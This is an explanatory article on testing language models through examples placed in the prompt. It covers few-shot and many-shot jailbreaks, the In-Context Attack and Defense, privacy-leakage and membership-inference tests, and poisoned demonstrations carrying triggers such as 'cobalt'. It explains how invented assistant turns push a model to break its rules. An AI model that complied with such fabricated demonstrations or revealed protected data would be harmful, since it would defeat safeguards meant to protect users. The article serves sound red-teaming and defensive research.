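# Testing language models with example-filled prompts: jailbreaks, privacy leakage and poisoned examples

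## How examples in a prompt change what a model does

Few-shot prompting means putting a few worked examples before a question in a prompt to a language model. The examples show what a good answer looks like, and the model usually answers the new question in the same manner. Developers rely on this tendency every day. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, lists examples among the most reliable ways to control the format, tone and structure of an answer. Security testers use the same tendency in red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. They write examples in which an assistant breaks its rules or gives out private data, or they slip a wrong example in among right ones, and then see how the model responds.

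### Models, safety training and prompts

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are numbers that developers set by training it on an enormous body of text. After this stage the model will continue almost any text, including vile text, so developers train it further. *DECODINGTRUST* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a large set of trustworthiness tests, describes this second stage for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of answers to adjust the weights so that the model is more likely to follow instructions and respect human values. Safety training is the part of this second stage that teaches a model to refuse dangerous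 requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to do what safety training taught it to refuse.

A prompt is everything the model receives before it answers. In a chat product, it begins with a system prompt, where the company that builds the product sets the assistant's role and rules. The user's and assistant's turns follow, and each part is labelled. A person at an ordinary chat window can write only the user's turns, but a programmer who calls the model directly can write the other parts too. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the caller normally sends the whole conversation with each request, and the earlier assistant turns need not have come from Claude. A tester can therefore invent a conversation in which the assistant has already broken its rules and send it to the model as history.

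### Learning from the prompt alone

The vocabulary of few-shot prompting comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) called a prompt zero-shot if it held only an instruction, one-shot if it added one demonstration, and few-shot if it held as many demonstrations as would fit, which at the time meant 10 to 100. They used the term in-context learning to describe how the model picked up the task from the prompt, with no change to its weights. The behaviour therefore lasts only while the demonstrations are in the prompt.

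It is an open question whether this counts as learning. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans toward recognition and describes the method as a way to activate knowledge the model already has. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) argued that solving a task from examples does not always amount to learning it. The difference matters to red teamers because, if recognition is the better account, examples of a misbehaving assistant bring out behaviour that remains from training and teach the model nothing new.

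In the usual notation, a demonstration is a pair (x₁, y₁), a question with its answer, and a prompt with k demonstrations runs from (x₁, y₁) to (xₖ, yₖ) and then poses a new question x. With an instruction I in front, the whole prompt is

[ I, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₖ, yₖ, x ]

and the model produces an answer y that is likely after all of that. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning*, note that ordinary services seldom use more than eight demonstrations, because further ones add length and little accuracy. Attackers have no such reason to stop, and prompts with dozens or hundreds of demonstrations go by the name of many-shot.

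### One assistant, four prompts

Suppose a bookshop runs a help assistant. Its system prompt contains a few customer records, each with a password hint, and one rule, which is never to reveal a hint. One customer, Mira Tolland, has the hint "grandmother's canal boat". The new question x asks for the hint on Mira's account. Four versions of the prompt differ only in what comes between the rule and that question.

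| Version | Demonstrations | Where the pattern points |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | None (k = 0) | Nowhere; the model has only the rule and its training to go on |
| Refusing | Four questions about other customers' hints, each with a polite refusal | To a fifth refusal, in line with the rule |
| Revealing | The same four questions, each answered with the hint | To Mira's hint, against the rule |
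| One corrupted | The refusing set, with the third answer swapped for one that reveals a hint | Mostly to a refusal, with one example pulling the other way |

The refusing and revealing versions contain the same questions, so any difference in the model's behaviour comes from the answers in the demonstrations. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) used this symmetry in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* to build an attack from examples of complying and a defence from examples of refusing. Wang and colleagues ran a test very similar to the bookshop one, using invented phone numbers, passwords and other personal details.

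The corrupted version follows a design by Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*. They start with correct demonstrations and replace the right answer yₚ at one position p with the answer that a different rule would give. Correct examples always outnumber the corrupted one. No instruction in their tasks revealed the rule, so the model had to infer it from the examples alone, such as by working out which arithmetic operation a symbol stood for. That makes a single bad example more dangerous than it would be in the bookshop, where the system prompt states the rule. It may also explain the apparent conflict with earlier work, recounted in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026), in which researchers scrambled the answers in the demonstrations and often saw little effect. The models in that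 work apparently took the topic and format from the examples and relied on their training for the rest.

### Three tests and who controls what

In a **jailbreak test**, the tester writes the demonstrations and the final question to try to make the model break a rule. The developer controls the weights and usually the system prompt, while the tester only needs to see the model's text. Wei and colleagues point out that their attack takes one pass through the model per request, while attacks that use the model's gradients to tune a string of characters often require the weights. The model fails if it complies with a request it should have refused. The password hint is a mild stand-in, since its rule comes from a shop's system prompt, while real jailbreak tests target refusals that safety training has built into the weights.

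**Leakage tests.** What matters here is whether true private information gets out. If the bookshop assistant answers with a hint that it has made up, it has broken its rule and leaked nothing. Wang and colleagues accordingly counted an email address as leaked only if the output contained it complete and correct. Who controls the prompt depends on where the secret lies:

- If it lies in the training data, the tester writes the whole prompt. Wang and colleagues listed the real names and addresses of several people as demonstrations and then asked for the address of somebody else.
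- If it lies in the conversation, a user has typed it in earlier, and the tester is another person who can query the model with that same conversation still in its prompt.
- If it lies in the demonstrations themselves, the owner of the service has written them, and the tester controls only x. A clinic might use patients' records as its worked examples.

Wen and colleagues study the clinic's case as membership inference. The tester already has a record x and its correct answer, and must decide whether x is among x₁ to xₖ. Earlier methods needed the probabilities that the model gave to its words, which commercial services rarely show, so they used only the text of the model's answers. A correct yes or no counts as a success, and since half of their test records were in the prompt, random guessing would be right half the time. The attack can work even when the assistant breaks no rules and answers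 every question properly, because how firmly it sticks to an answer can reveal that a certain patient's record is in its prompt.

In **poisoning tests**, the user is the victim. The user writes the instruction and the question in good faith but takes the demonstrations from a source that a third party has altered, such as a file of sample customer support conversations. The attacker controls one or more of the pairs (xₚ, yₚ), and perhaps nothing else, and does not need to see the model's output. Researchers who study these attacks often have more access than an attacker would. Jiao and colleagues read the internal states of small open models, which requires access to the weights. They did this to explain the errors, and the attack itself does not require it.

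Some poisoned demonstrations teach a wrong answer. Others carry a trigger, a word or phrase meant to make the model give the attacker's answer. Wang and colleagues put the meaningless token "cf" into film reviews and labelled those reviews positive, regardless of what they said, to test whether the model would then call any review containing "cf" positive. In the bookshop, the altered examples might reveal Mira's hint whenever the customer's question contains "cobalt" and refuse otherwise. The model fails if "cobalt" in a new question makes it reveal the hint.

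The same prompt can be used for two of these tests. The revealing version in the table tests for jailbreaks if the scorer checks whether the assistant complied, and for leakage if the scorer compares the answer with Mira's record.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define the attack success rate as the fraction of attacks that somebody or something judged successful. They call whatever makes that decision the judge: a person, a list of forbidden phrases or another language model, which looks at a response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. (Judges make mistakes, and the rate inherits them.)

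Suppose a tester asks the bookshop assistant 20 different questions about hints, each after the four revealing demonstrations, and the judge marks 9 responses as successes for the attack. The attack success rate is 9/20, or 45%. To measure the effect of the demonstrations, the tester also needs the rate without them. If the assistant gives away 2 hints out of 20 with no demonstrations in the prompt, that rate is 10%, and the demonstrations account for the other 35 percentage points.

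A poisoning test with a trigger needs to measure both the attack success rate and the clean accuracy, which is the assistant's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. Suppose the tester asks 20 questions that contain "cobalt" and 20 that do not. If the assistant reveals the hint in response to 16 of the "cobalt" questions, the attack success rate is 80%. If it correctly refuses 19 of the ordinary ones, its clean accuracy is 95%. An assistant that revealed every hint to everybody would have an attack success rate of 100% and a clean accuracy of zero, and the shop would notice within a day. The poisoned assistant with 80% and 95% is a worse problem because it would nearly always pass a routine check with ordinary questions.

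### Why examples can outweigh an instruction

A model can follow four examples over a plain rule, and something similar happens in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a conversation in which the model Qwen3 wrote a long Python tutorial. When the user then asked it to reflect on that response, Qwen3 wrote the tutorial again instead.

Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, tested this in a controlled experiment with harmless tasks. A user tells the model to do one thing in every answer, such as translate into Russian. The conversation then contains between 1 and 50 prewritten assistant turns that do something else, such as translate into French, before the model has to answer the next question. When the instruction demanded a fixed phrase, average compliance ranged from 1% to 99% across 13 models, and general benchmark scores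 did little to predict a model's compliance.

One explanation is that training on text rewards the likely continuation, and after an assistant has answered four times in one way, a fifth answer of the same kind is likely. Wei and colleagues express this mathematically, using a mixture of safe and harmful text whose balance the demonstrations shift. Work on many-shot jailbreaking found that the effect grows with the number of examples, following a power law. Camassa and Shiller suspect that components inside the model that copy earlier tokens are responsible. In support, they observe that 11 of the 13 models held to the instruction better when the answers were long and varied than when every turn repeated one phrase. The other two, Meta's Llama models, showed the opposite pattern, so copying cannot fully explain the effect.

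The examples are also evidence about what the user wants. In one run, Camassa and Shiller let the model Hermes-4 reason in writing before it answered. After 43 French translations, it concluded that the user had probably asked for Russian by mistake, an understandable inference. In another run, it settled on the instructed answer, "USA", in its reasoning but still output "EU", the word in the examples. Misreading the user's intention explains the translation case but not this one.

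Position also matters, since examples usually come after the rule and closer to the question. In the realistic prompts of *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), models followed the later of two conflicting lines more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and setting. Developers have tried to counter this by training models to prioritize the system prompt over user messages and user messages over text from tools, but *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites experiments in which that ranking proved unreliable.

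Examples don't always override the instruction. GPT-5.2 followed the instruction in 57% of Camassa and Shiller's longer tasks without reasoning and in 92% with it. The content of the instruction can matter too. Claude Opus 4.6 kept to fixed phrases that were true or friendly, such as "I love being helpful", 87% of the time, and to their opposites only 6% of the time, though most of the other models showed a much smaller gap or none. Examples may therefore be less likely to override a rule that agrees with a model's training, such as refusing dangerous requests, than an arbitrary one, such as a bookshop's rule about password hints.

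## A few examples of a model complying: the In-Context Attack

Wei and colleagues' In-Context Attack begins a prompt with demonstrations of a model complying with requests that safety training has taught models to refuse, then adds a new request of that kind. They tested it with 1 to 20 demonstrations on four main models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2-Chat, with three repetitions.

The test requests came from AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions, and HarmBench, a later collection with its own classifier for scoring responses. For their own check, Wei and colleagues searched each response for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and had a language model judge it too. They read the response themselves when the two results differed.

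### Results with 1 to 20 demonstrations

Without demonstrations, GPT-4 complied with none of the AdvBench requests. Five demonstrations raised the attack success rate to 1%, ten to 46%, and twenty to 81%. A tester who stopped at five would have reported that the attack didn't work on GPT-4. On HarmBench, the rate rose from 11% to 65%.

The HarmBench figure is better evidence than the AdvBench one because Wei and colleagues took their demonstrations from AdvBench, which contains repetitive requests. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) used a subset of 50 AdvBench requests that earlier researchers had chosen to remove duplicates and near-duplicates, and even that subset includes three requests about hacking government databases. With twenty demonstrations in the prompt, one may well closely resemble the AdvBench test request, so that the model only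 has to rephrase its answer. This is less likely with HarmBench requests. The rise was 54 percentage points on HarmBench and 81 on AdvBench, but the benchmarks also differ in their requests and scoring, so overlap may not explain the whole gap.

### A model as a blend of two kinds of text

Wei and colleagues also gave a mathematical account of why so few examples might be enough. It treats the model as a blend of two sources of text:

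P(s) = λ·H(s) + (1 − λ)·S(s)

P(s) is the probability that the model gives to text s. H is a distribution over text in which harmful requests get harmful answers, and S is a distribution over text in which they get safe ones. The weight λ is the share of the harmful source. Safety training reduces λ, but Wei and colleagues think it unrealistic to expect exactly zero, because the training data contains toxic text. This setup formalizes the recognition view of in-context learning, since demonstrations don't change λ but provide evidence about which source the conversation came from. A transcript in which an assistant has complied with ten harmful requests is much more likely under H than under S, so the model continues it as H would.

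To get a number out of this, take a prompt with k demonstrations of compliance and compare its probability under the two sources. Wei and colleagues assume that H and S are equally likely to produce any given question, so the questions cancel. They also assume that context does not affect either source from within: H answers a question in the same way whatever came before it, and so does S. That makes it possible to compare the k answers one at a time. Their last assumption is that a typical harmful answer is more than e^Δ times as likely under H as under S, for some Δ greater than zero. Multiplying k such factors together gives

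S(prompt) / H(prompt) ≤ e^(−kΔ)

Now score the harmfulness of every possible answer from 0 to 1. Wei and colleagues prove that, after the demonstrations, the model's average score falls short of the average under H alone by at most (2/λ)·e^(−kΔ). To bring this shortfall down to some small number ε, it is enough to have

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln(1/λ) + ln(1/ε))

Here ε is a tolerance, the largest acceptable shortfall. Differential privacy, a guarantee about individual records in a dataset, also uses ε for its privacy budget, an unrelated quantity.

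Suppose Δ = 2, which makes each harmful answer about 7.4 times as likely under H as under S, and ε = 0.05. If λ is one in a million (10⁻⁶), the bracket comes to 0.69 + 13.82 + 3.00 = 17.51. Half of that is about 8.8, so 9 demonstrations are enough. If λ is 10⁻¹², the bracket comes to 31.32, and 16 demonstrations are enough. If safety training made harmful text a million times rarer, the attacker would therefore need only seven more demonstrations, because the formula depends on the logarithm of λ.

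The theory also roughly matches the shape of the GPT-4 results. With λ = 10⁻⁶ and a factor of exactly e² per example, the harmful source accounts for about 2% of the model's behaviour after five demonstrations, 55% after seven and more than 98% after nine. GPT-4's rate also barely changed at first and then rose steeply. The fit is worse at the end of the curve. A curve of this form that passes through 1% at five demonstrations and 46% at ten would be above 99.9% at twenty, where Wei and colleagues measured 81%. Perhaps some requests have a much smaller λ than others, which would flatten the curve, but λ and Δ can already be chosen to fit the data.

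A realistic Δ is also a problem for the theory, because the formula compares the probabilities of whole answers, which differ greatly even when the probabilities of individual tokens barely do. If an answer has 200 tokens and each is 5% more likely under H, Δ is almost 10. Two demonstrations should then be enough for λ = 10⁻⁶, but the attack failed on GPT-4 even with five.

### Testing the assumption about context

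The assumption that context does not change H and S themselves is hard to reconcile with ordinary few-shot prompting. Suppose the four refusals in the bookshop prompt were all in rhyming verse. A model that was certain to refuse would probably refuse the fifth customer in verse too, but under Wei and colleagues' assumption S would give the same refusals as it gives with no examples. Developers put examples in prompts to change the form of an answer in this way.

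Even if verse is irrelevant to safety and the theory only needs to predict the balance between complying and refusing, it has trouble with that too. Long, varied answers should influence the model more than one short phrase repeated, because they should carry more evidence about their source. In most of the models Camassa and Shiller tested, the repeated phrase had more influence, though their tasks were harmless, so the comparison is indirect.

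Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They put three examples of innocent conversation, such as a question about the capital of France, between a system prompt and a harmful request disguised with one of six known jailbreaks. H and S would name the same capital, so the examples carry no evidence about the source and, according to the theory, should have no effect. But the share of safe responses from Qwen-7B-Chat fell from 96.5% to 75.3% when the system prompt described safe answering as the model's task, and the share from Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B rose from 94.9% to 99.2% when the system prompt described the model as a safe assistant.

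Wang, Yang and colleagues keep the idea of evidence but replace the two sources with a whole range of latent concepts, each written θ. After a set F of demonstrations, the probability of each concept is

P(θ | F) ∝ P(θ) · P(y₁ | x₁, θ) · … · P(yₖ | xₖ, θ)

which is Bayes' rule, with each demonstration multiplying in its own evidence. To explain why examples can also do damage, they add a second mechanism. A model spreads a fixed amount of attention over the tokens in its prompt, so an instruction of length L₀ followed by examples of length L_F gets a share of roughly L₀/(L₀ + L_F). Thirty tokens of instruction before 270 tokens of examples would be left with about a tenth.

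This second mechanism doesn't explain the pattern very well, so the experiment is better evidence against Wei and colleagues' simple explanation than for this one. The two system prompts are about equally long and both come first, so examples should dilute them equally, yet with ordinary models one tended to gain and the other to lose. Dilution would also require longer examples to do more harm, but they didn't reliably do so. Qwen-7B-Chat lost 21.2 points with the short innocent examples and 13.6 with the longer examples of refusing.

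### Examples of refusing as a defence

The In-Context Defense reverses the attack by having a developer put one or two harmful requests, each with a refusal, before the user's prompt. Wei and colleagues chose the requests at random from AdvBench and had the model write the refusals.

An earlier version of their paper reports tests of this against other people's attacks on three open models, Llama-2, Vicuna and Falcon. One attack adds the same precomputed string of characters to any harmful request. AutoDAN evolves a readable prompt over many rounds of mutation and selection. GCG uses the model's gradients to tune a new string for each request. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rates with zero, one and two refusals in the prompt, in that order. For the precomputed strings, it shows the results for whichever of two strings worked better on that model.

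| Attack | Vicuna | Llama-2 | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made string | 90% → 17% → 6% | 41% → 0% → 0% | 94% → 0% → 0% |
| AutoDAN | 91% → 86% → 81% | 12% → 7% → 2% | 81% → 14% → 3% |
| GCG, tuned to each request | 95% → 81% → 65% | 38% → 26% → 20% | 92% → 13% → 1% |

The defence stopped nearly all attacks that used ready-made strings. These were the easiest to stop because the strings had been built without refusals in the prompt. When AutoDAN and GCG ran their searches with the defence in place, they still succeeded against Vicuna most of the time. Wei and colleagues suspected that AutoDAN succeeded because its prompts were four times as long as the refusals. The GCG searches ran for only 50 steps against Vicuna and 100 against the other models, compared with 500 for the ready-made strings, so longer searches might have succeeded more often.

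The defence's measured side effects were small. Adding one refusal to the prompt increased the running time by about 5%, and adding two increased it by 12%. With two refusals, the three models' average score on tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding, fell from 62.0 to 60.2. Most of that drop came from Falcon, which fell from 59.4 to 53.5 and was also the model that the defence protected best. A model that has just seen two refusals might also start refusing harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. This is the most obvious side effect to look for, but GLUE is a poor test of it because it contains few such questions.

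Against the In-Context Attack itself, the defence was much weaker. With ten examples of compliance in the prompt, the attack success rate fell from 87% only to 56%. The blend theory predicts a weakness here. If every answer carries the same amount of evidence, each refusal cancels one example of compliance, and two refusals against ten leave the attacker with eight. (Later work on many-shot prompts found that the defence helped little there either.)

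Wei and colleagues used their theory to explain why defenders need fewer examples than attackers. For refusals, the term ln(1/λ) in the bound becomes ln(1/(1 − λ)), which is practically zero when λ is tiny. With Δ = 2 and ε = 0.05, the bound then gives 2, in line with the one or two refusals they used. This agreement is less impressive than it looks because the 2 comes from slack in the proof. A model with λ = 10⁻⁶ is already within one part in a million of S before it sees any refusal, so the theory's true answer for a plain harmful request is zero. A defender needs examples because a jailbreak has already shifted the model, but the theory has no term for jailbreaks other than demonstrations.

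Newer tests make the defence look less dependable. Wang, Yang and colleagues also tried three examples of refusing against the same six jailbreaks. On AdvBench, the four models that answered without a reasoning step became an average of 2.2 percentage points safer when the system prompt described a safe assistant, but about 7 points less safe when it described a safe task. With its reasoning mode switched on, Qwen3-8B became less safe under both prompts. Its share of safe responses fell from 90.8% to 77.6% with the assistant prompt and from 77.4% to 61.5% with the task prompt. Averaged over four benchmarks, with the reasoning model included, refusals lowered safety by 0.9 points under the assistant prompt and by 4.0 under the task prompt. These drops conflict with the blend theory, under which an example of refusing could never make a model less safe. The results varied widely between models,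 so a developer would have to test the defence on the exact model and system prompt in use.

### Repeat tests and the disagreement over Llama-2-Chat

Other researchers have had mixed success with the attack. In *EasyJailbreak*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a common framework for eleven jailbreaks and ran them all on AdvBench, with the settings from the original papers and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The In-Context Attack succeeded 81% of the time on the 13-billion-weight version of Vicuna, 75% on Mistral-7B and 51% on the smaller Vicuna. It succeeded 1% of the time on GPT-4 and never on GPT-3.5. Wei and colleagues reported 81% on GPT-4, but only 1% when they used five demonstrations, so a smaller number of examples could explain the difference.

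Results for Llama-2-Chat are less consistent. Wei and colleagues reported a 58% success rate on AdvBench, but Zhou and colleagues got 0% on both the 7-billion-weight and 13-billion-weight models. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Few-Shot Jailbreaking Can Circumvent Aligned Language Models and Their Defenses*, found that plain few-shot jailbreaking had some success on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat but almost none on Llama-2-7B-Chat. They described this as consistent with Wei and colleagues' findings, which is true of the earlier version of that paper but not of the version reporting 58%. Nguyen and colleagues ran the attack on Llama-2-7B in 2026 with twenty demonstrations and 50 requests, and none of their three judges counted any successes.

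Three groups measured success rates at or near zero, where Wei and colleagues measured 58%. None of the three clearly repeated the original test. Zheng and colleagues used at most eight demonstrations on this model, and results on GPT-4 changed considerably between five and ten. Nguyen and colleagues used twenty, but they limited the model to 2,048 tokens of context. Twenty answers of 100 tokens each would nearly fill that before counting the questions, so the software may have cut off some of the examples. The system prompt may also explain the difference. Zheng and colleagues note that attacks in which a second language model writes the requests can work poorly against Llama-2-Chat when testers use its correct system prompt, and the same may be true of the In-Context Attack. Until somebody runs twenty complete demonstrations under the original conditions and gets a similar number, the 58%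 is weak evidence that a few plain examples can defeat Llama-2-Chat's training.

Success on a weakly defended model can also mislead, because such a model may comply without any examples. On Vicuna-7B, Nguyen and colleagues measured a success rate with examples of 40% using a list of refusal phrases as the judge, 4% using a trained classifier, and 44% using the model Qwen3-30B with a written scoring guide. Without examples, the same requests scored 30%, 4% and 24%, so the examples added 10 points, nothing or 20 points, depending on the judge. On Qwen3-8B, the newest of their three models, the rates were 2%, 0% and 2% with twenty examples, and 8%, 0% and 0% without any. These figures give no evidence that the examples helped the attacker, since 2% of the 50 requests is a single response.

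## Hundreds of examples: many-shot jailbreaking

Wei and colleagues stopped at 20 demonstrations. Using many more requires a long context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once. At the start of 2023, a typical window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024, some models could take 1,000,000, according to Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024). In the technical paper behind that summary, *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) used longer windows to include up to 256 demonstrations of an assistant doing what it should refuse to do.

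### Five models and three kinds of behaviour

The prompts differed from a few-shot jailbreak only in length. An internal Anthropic model without safety training wrote the demonstrations.

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, but ran most of their experiments only on Claude 2.0. All five models date from 2023, so the figures below describe old systems. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tried to jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attempt, and that the cost of breaking a model varied more than a hundredfold among the four. These tests covered jailbreaks in general, so they don't show how well current models resist many-shot prompts in particular.

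The 2024 experiments covered three kinds of behaviour:

- **Malicious use.** The model receives a request for violent or hateful content, deception, discrimination, or help with illegal or regulated goods. The attack succeeds if the model gives a harmful answer.
- **Malevolent personality.** The model answers yes-or-no questions that measure traits such as psychopathy and narcissism. The attack succeeds if it picks the answer that a person with the trait would pick.
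- **Insults.** The model receives one of 568 innocent questions, such as one from somebody who wants to buy a guitar. The attack succeeds if the reply is abusive.

Only the malicious requests test what people usually mean by a jailbreak. The personality questions are a much weaker test, because a model answering at random would give the malevolent answer half the time. Claude 2.0 judged the responses to malicious requests and the insults, so in most experiments it was grading its own answers. Its judgments matched human labels about 98% of the time on 2,000 responses to malicious requests.

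### Success rates on Claude 2.0

In their summary of the main result, Anil and colleagues say the attack failed completely on Claude 2.0 with 5 demonstrations and worked consistently with 256. Their figures for malicious requests, which go up to 205 demonstrations, show a slower change.

| Demonstrations | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
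| 4 | 0% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 16 | 0% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 64 | 13.7% | 36.7% | 33.2% | 31.3% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

"Consistently" overstates the attack's success on requests for violent or hateful content. Even with 205 demonstrations, in a prompt of nearly 70,000 tokens, the attack still failed on three in five of these requests to Claude 2.0. The word fits the milder behaviours better. The success rate for insults passed 50% at around 8 demonstrations and 90% at 256. On the psychopathy questions, all five models gave the malevolent answer almost every time once the prompt contained around 128 demonstrations. The number of examples an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants.

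Every percentage in the table is a multiple of 1/256, so each was apparently measured on 256 requests. That gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points for rates near 50%. Anil and colleagues published no error bars, arguing that a trend across several datasets matters more than a precise number on one. The overall rise is far too large to be due to chance. Their observation that the success rate showed no sign of levelling off is less certain, because the rate for discrimination rose only 3 points between 128 and 205 demonstrations.

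As with the In-Context Attack on GPT-4, a short test would have missed the problem, since 8 demonstrations produced success rates of about 1% at most. The number of demonstrations still matters because researchers now use many-shot prompts as a standard baseline for new attacks. *Safety Paradox* (2026), which tests a new jailbreak on models including Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3.2, limits the many-shot attack to thirty demonstrations so that the prompt fits every model's context window. On Claude 2.0, 32 demonstrations produced success rates between 4% and 18%, far below the rates for 205, so a low score with thirty would be weak evidence that a model can resist hundreds.

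### A repeat on HarmBench

Outsiders can't rerun the main experiments exactly, because Anthropic kept the code, most of the data and some of the models private. To partly make up for this, a separate group within the team tested Claude 2.0 on HarmBench, the public collection of harmful requests that Wei and colleagues also used. They wrote their own code, accessed the model through Anthropic's public interface and used GPT-4 as the judge.

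With 128 demonstrations, the attack succeeded on 31% of HarmBench's 200 standard requests. The best earlier attack that HarmBench's creators had tried on Claude 2.0 succeeded on 2%. Combining the many-shot prompt with other known jailbreaks raised the rate to about 40%.

Anil and colleagues fairly call this an unofficial attempt at replication. It involved different people and different code, so a programming error or a quirk of the private questions is unlikely to explain the main result. But the group belonged to the same team and tested the same model, so the repeat can't show that outsiders would find the same thing, or that the rates carry over to other developers' models. The demonstrations also came from answers to the same 200 requests that supplied the test questions, so some may have closely resembled the request under test. The same problem made the AdvBench results for the In-Context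 Attack harder to interpret. Such overlap could raise the measured success rate, whereas the judge, GPT-4, probably lowered it. GPT-4 agreed with HarmBench's own labels on 91% of a large sample, and where they differed, GPT-4 was usually the one that labelled the response harmless.

### Counting successes and measuring probabilities

Success rates can miss large changes when successes are rare. Suppose that longer prompts raise the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in ten thousand. A tester who tries 256 requests will almost certainly see no successes in either case and conclude that nothing has changed. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular response. Lower values mean that the response is more likely. A probability of one in a million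 corresponds to 13.8 and one in ten thousand to 9.2, so the change is easy to see.

To take the measurement, they wrote a harmful answer a\* to the final question q\* in advance. They then computed

−log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

and averaged it over many questions and many sets of demonstrations. The model doesn't have to write anything, because it assigns a probability to every token of a text as it reads. One pass over a prompt with 100 demonstrations gives a value for each of the 100 answers, conditional on those before it. The method does require a service that reveals these probabilities, and Google DeepMind's models are missing from the study because theirs didn't.

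The drawback of negative log-likelihood is that it measures the probability of one exact wording. For the long answers to malicious requests, the values for Claude 2.0 ran from roughly 400 to 560. A value of 400 corresponds to a probability with more than 170 zeros after the decimal point, yet the same model complied with most requests for deception, using different wording, once it had seen enough demonstrations. For a long answer, therefore, only changes in the negative log-likelihood are very informative, and its level doesn't show how often an attack succeeds.

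A fall in negative log-likelihood does not always come with a higher success rate. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave the newer Llama-3.1-8B increasing numbers of harmful demonstrations. The negative log-likelihood fell steadily, but the success rate stayed close to zero over most of the range. Models generally predict text better when they have more context, so a falling value may mean that the model has picked up the style and layout of the answers while remaining just as likely to refuse. Developers therefore need to measure both the negative log-likelihood, to detect changes while attacks are still far from succeeding, and the success rate, to check whether those changes lead to successful attacks.

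### The power law

Across all three kinds of behaviour, Anil and colleagues found that one formula described the average negative log-likelihood after n demonstrations:

C·n^(−α) + K

This is a power law, a relationship in which one quantity depends on another raised to a fixed power. It has three parameters:

- C sets the starting height. With K at zero, C is the value after a single demonstration.
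- α, the exponent, sets how fast the value falls as demonstrations accumulate. If α is zero, more examples make no difference.
- K is the floor that the value approaches as n grows without limit.

When K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides of the formula gives log C − α·log n. On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line with intercept log C and slope −α, so researchers call C the intercept and α the slope.

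The table compares two hypothetical models, one with C = 4 and one whose safety training has doubled C to 8. Both have α = 0.5 and K = 0. In both cases the harmful answer is a single word, so its probability is also the chance that the attack succeeds.

| Demonstrations | Value, C = 4 | Probability | Value, C = 8 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.8% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 2 | 13.5% | 4 | 1.8% |
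| 16 | 1 | 36.8% | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 1 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 77.9% | 0.5 | 60.7% |
| 1,024 | 0.125 | 88.2% | 0.25 | 77.9% |

With one demonstration, the extra training cuts the attacker's chances by a factor of about 55. But every value in the C = 8 column matches the C = 4 value one row higher, so the attacker can get back to the old probability by using four times as many demonstrations. In general, if training multiplies C by m, the attacker needs m^(1/α) times as many.

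Changing the exponent has a much larger effect. With C back at 4, an attacker who wants a probability of 77.9% needs 256 demonstrations if α is 0.5 and 65,536 if α is 0.25. Raising the floor, K, can stop the attack altogether. If K were 2, the probability could never exceed 13.5%, however long the prompt. A defence that only raises C delays the attack until context windows grow enough to fit the extra examples. A window that expands from 4,000 tokens to 1,000,000 has room for 250 times as many examples, which in this invented case would cancel an almost sixteenfold increase in C.

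The formula divides by zero at n = 0, so the intercept isn't literally the model's behaviour without demonstrations, although Anil and colleagues use it as a stand-in for that. In an appendix, they give a version that avoids this problem, C·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α) + K, where n_c is another constant. This version described the psychopathy results accurately even for small n, but they acknowledge that it may fit better just because it has an extra parameter.

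### Harmless tasks and rival formulas

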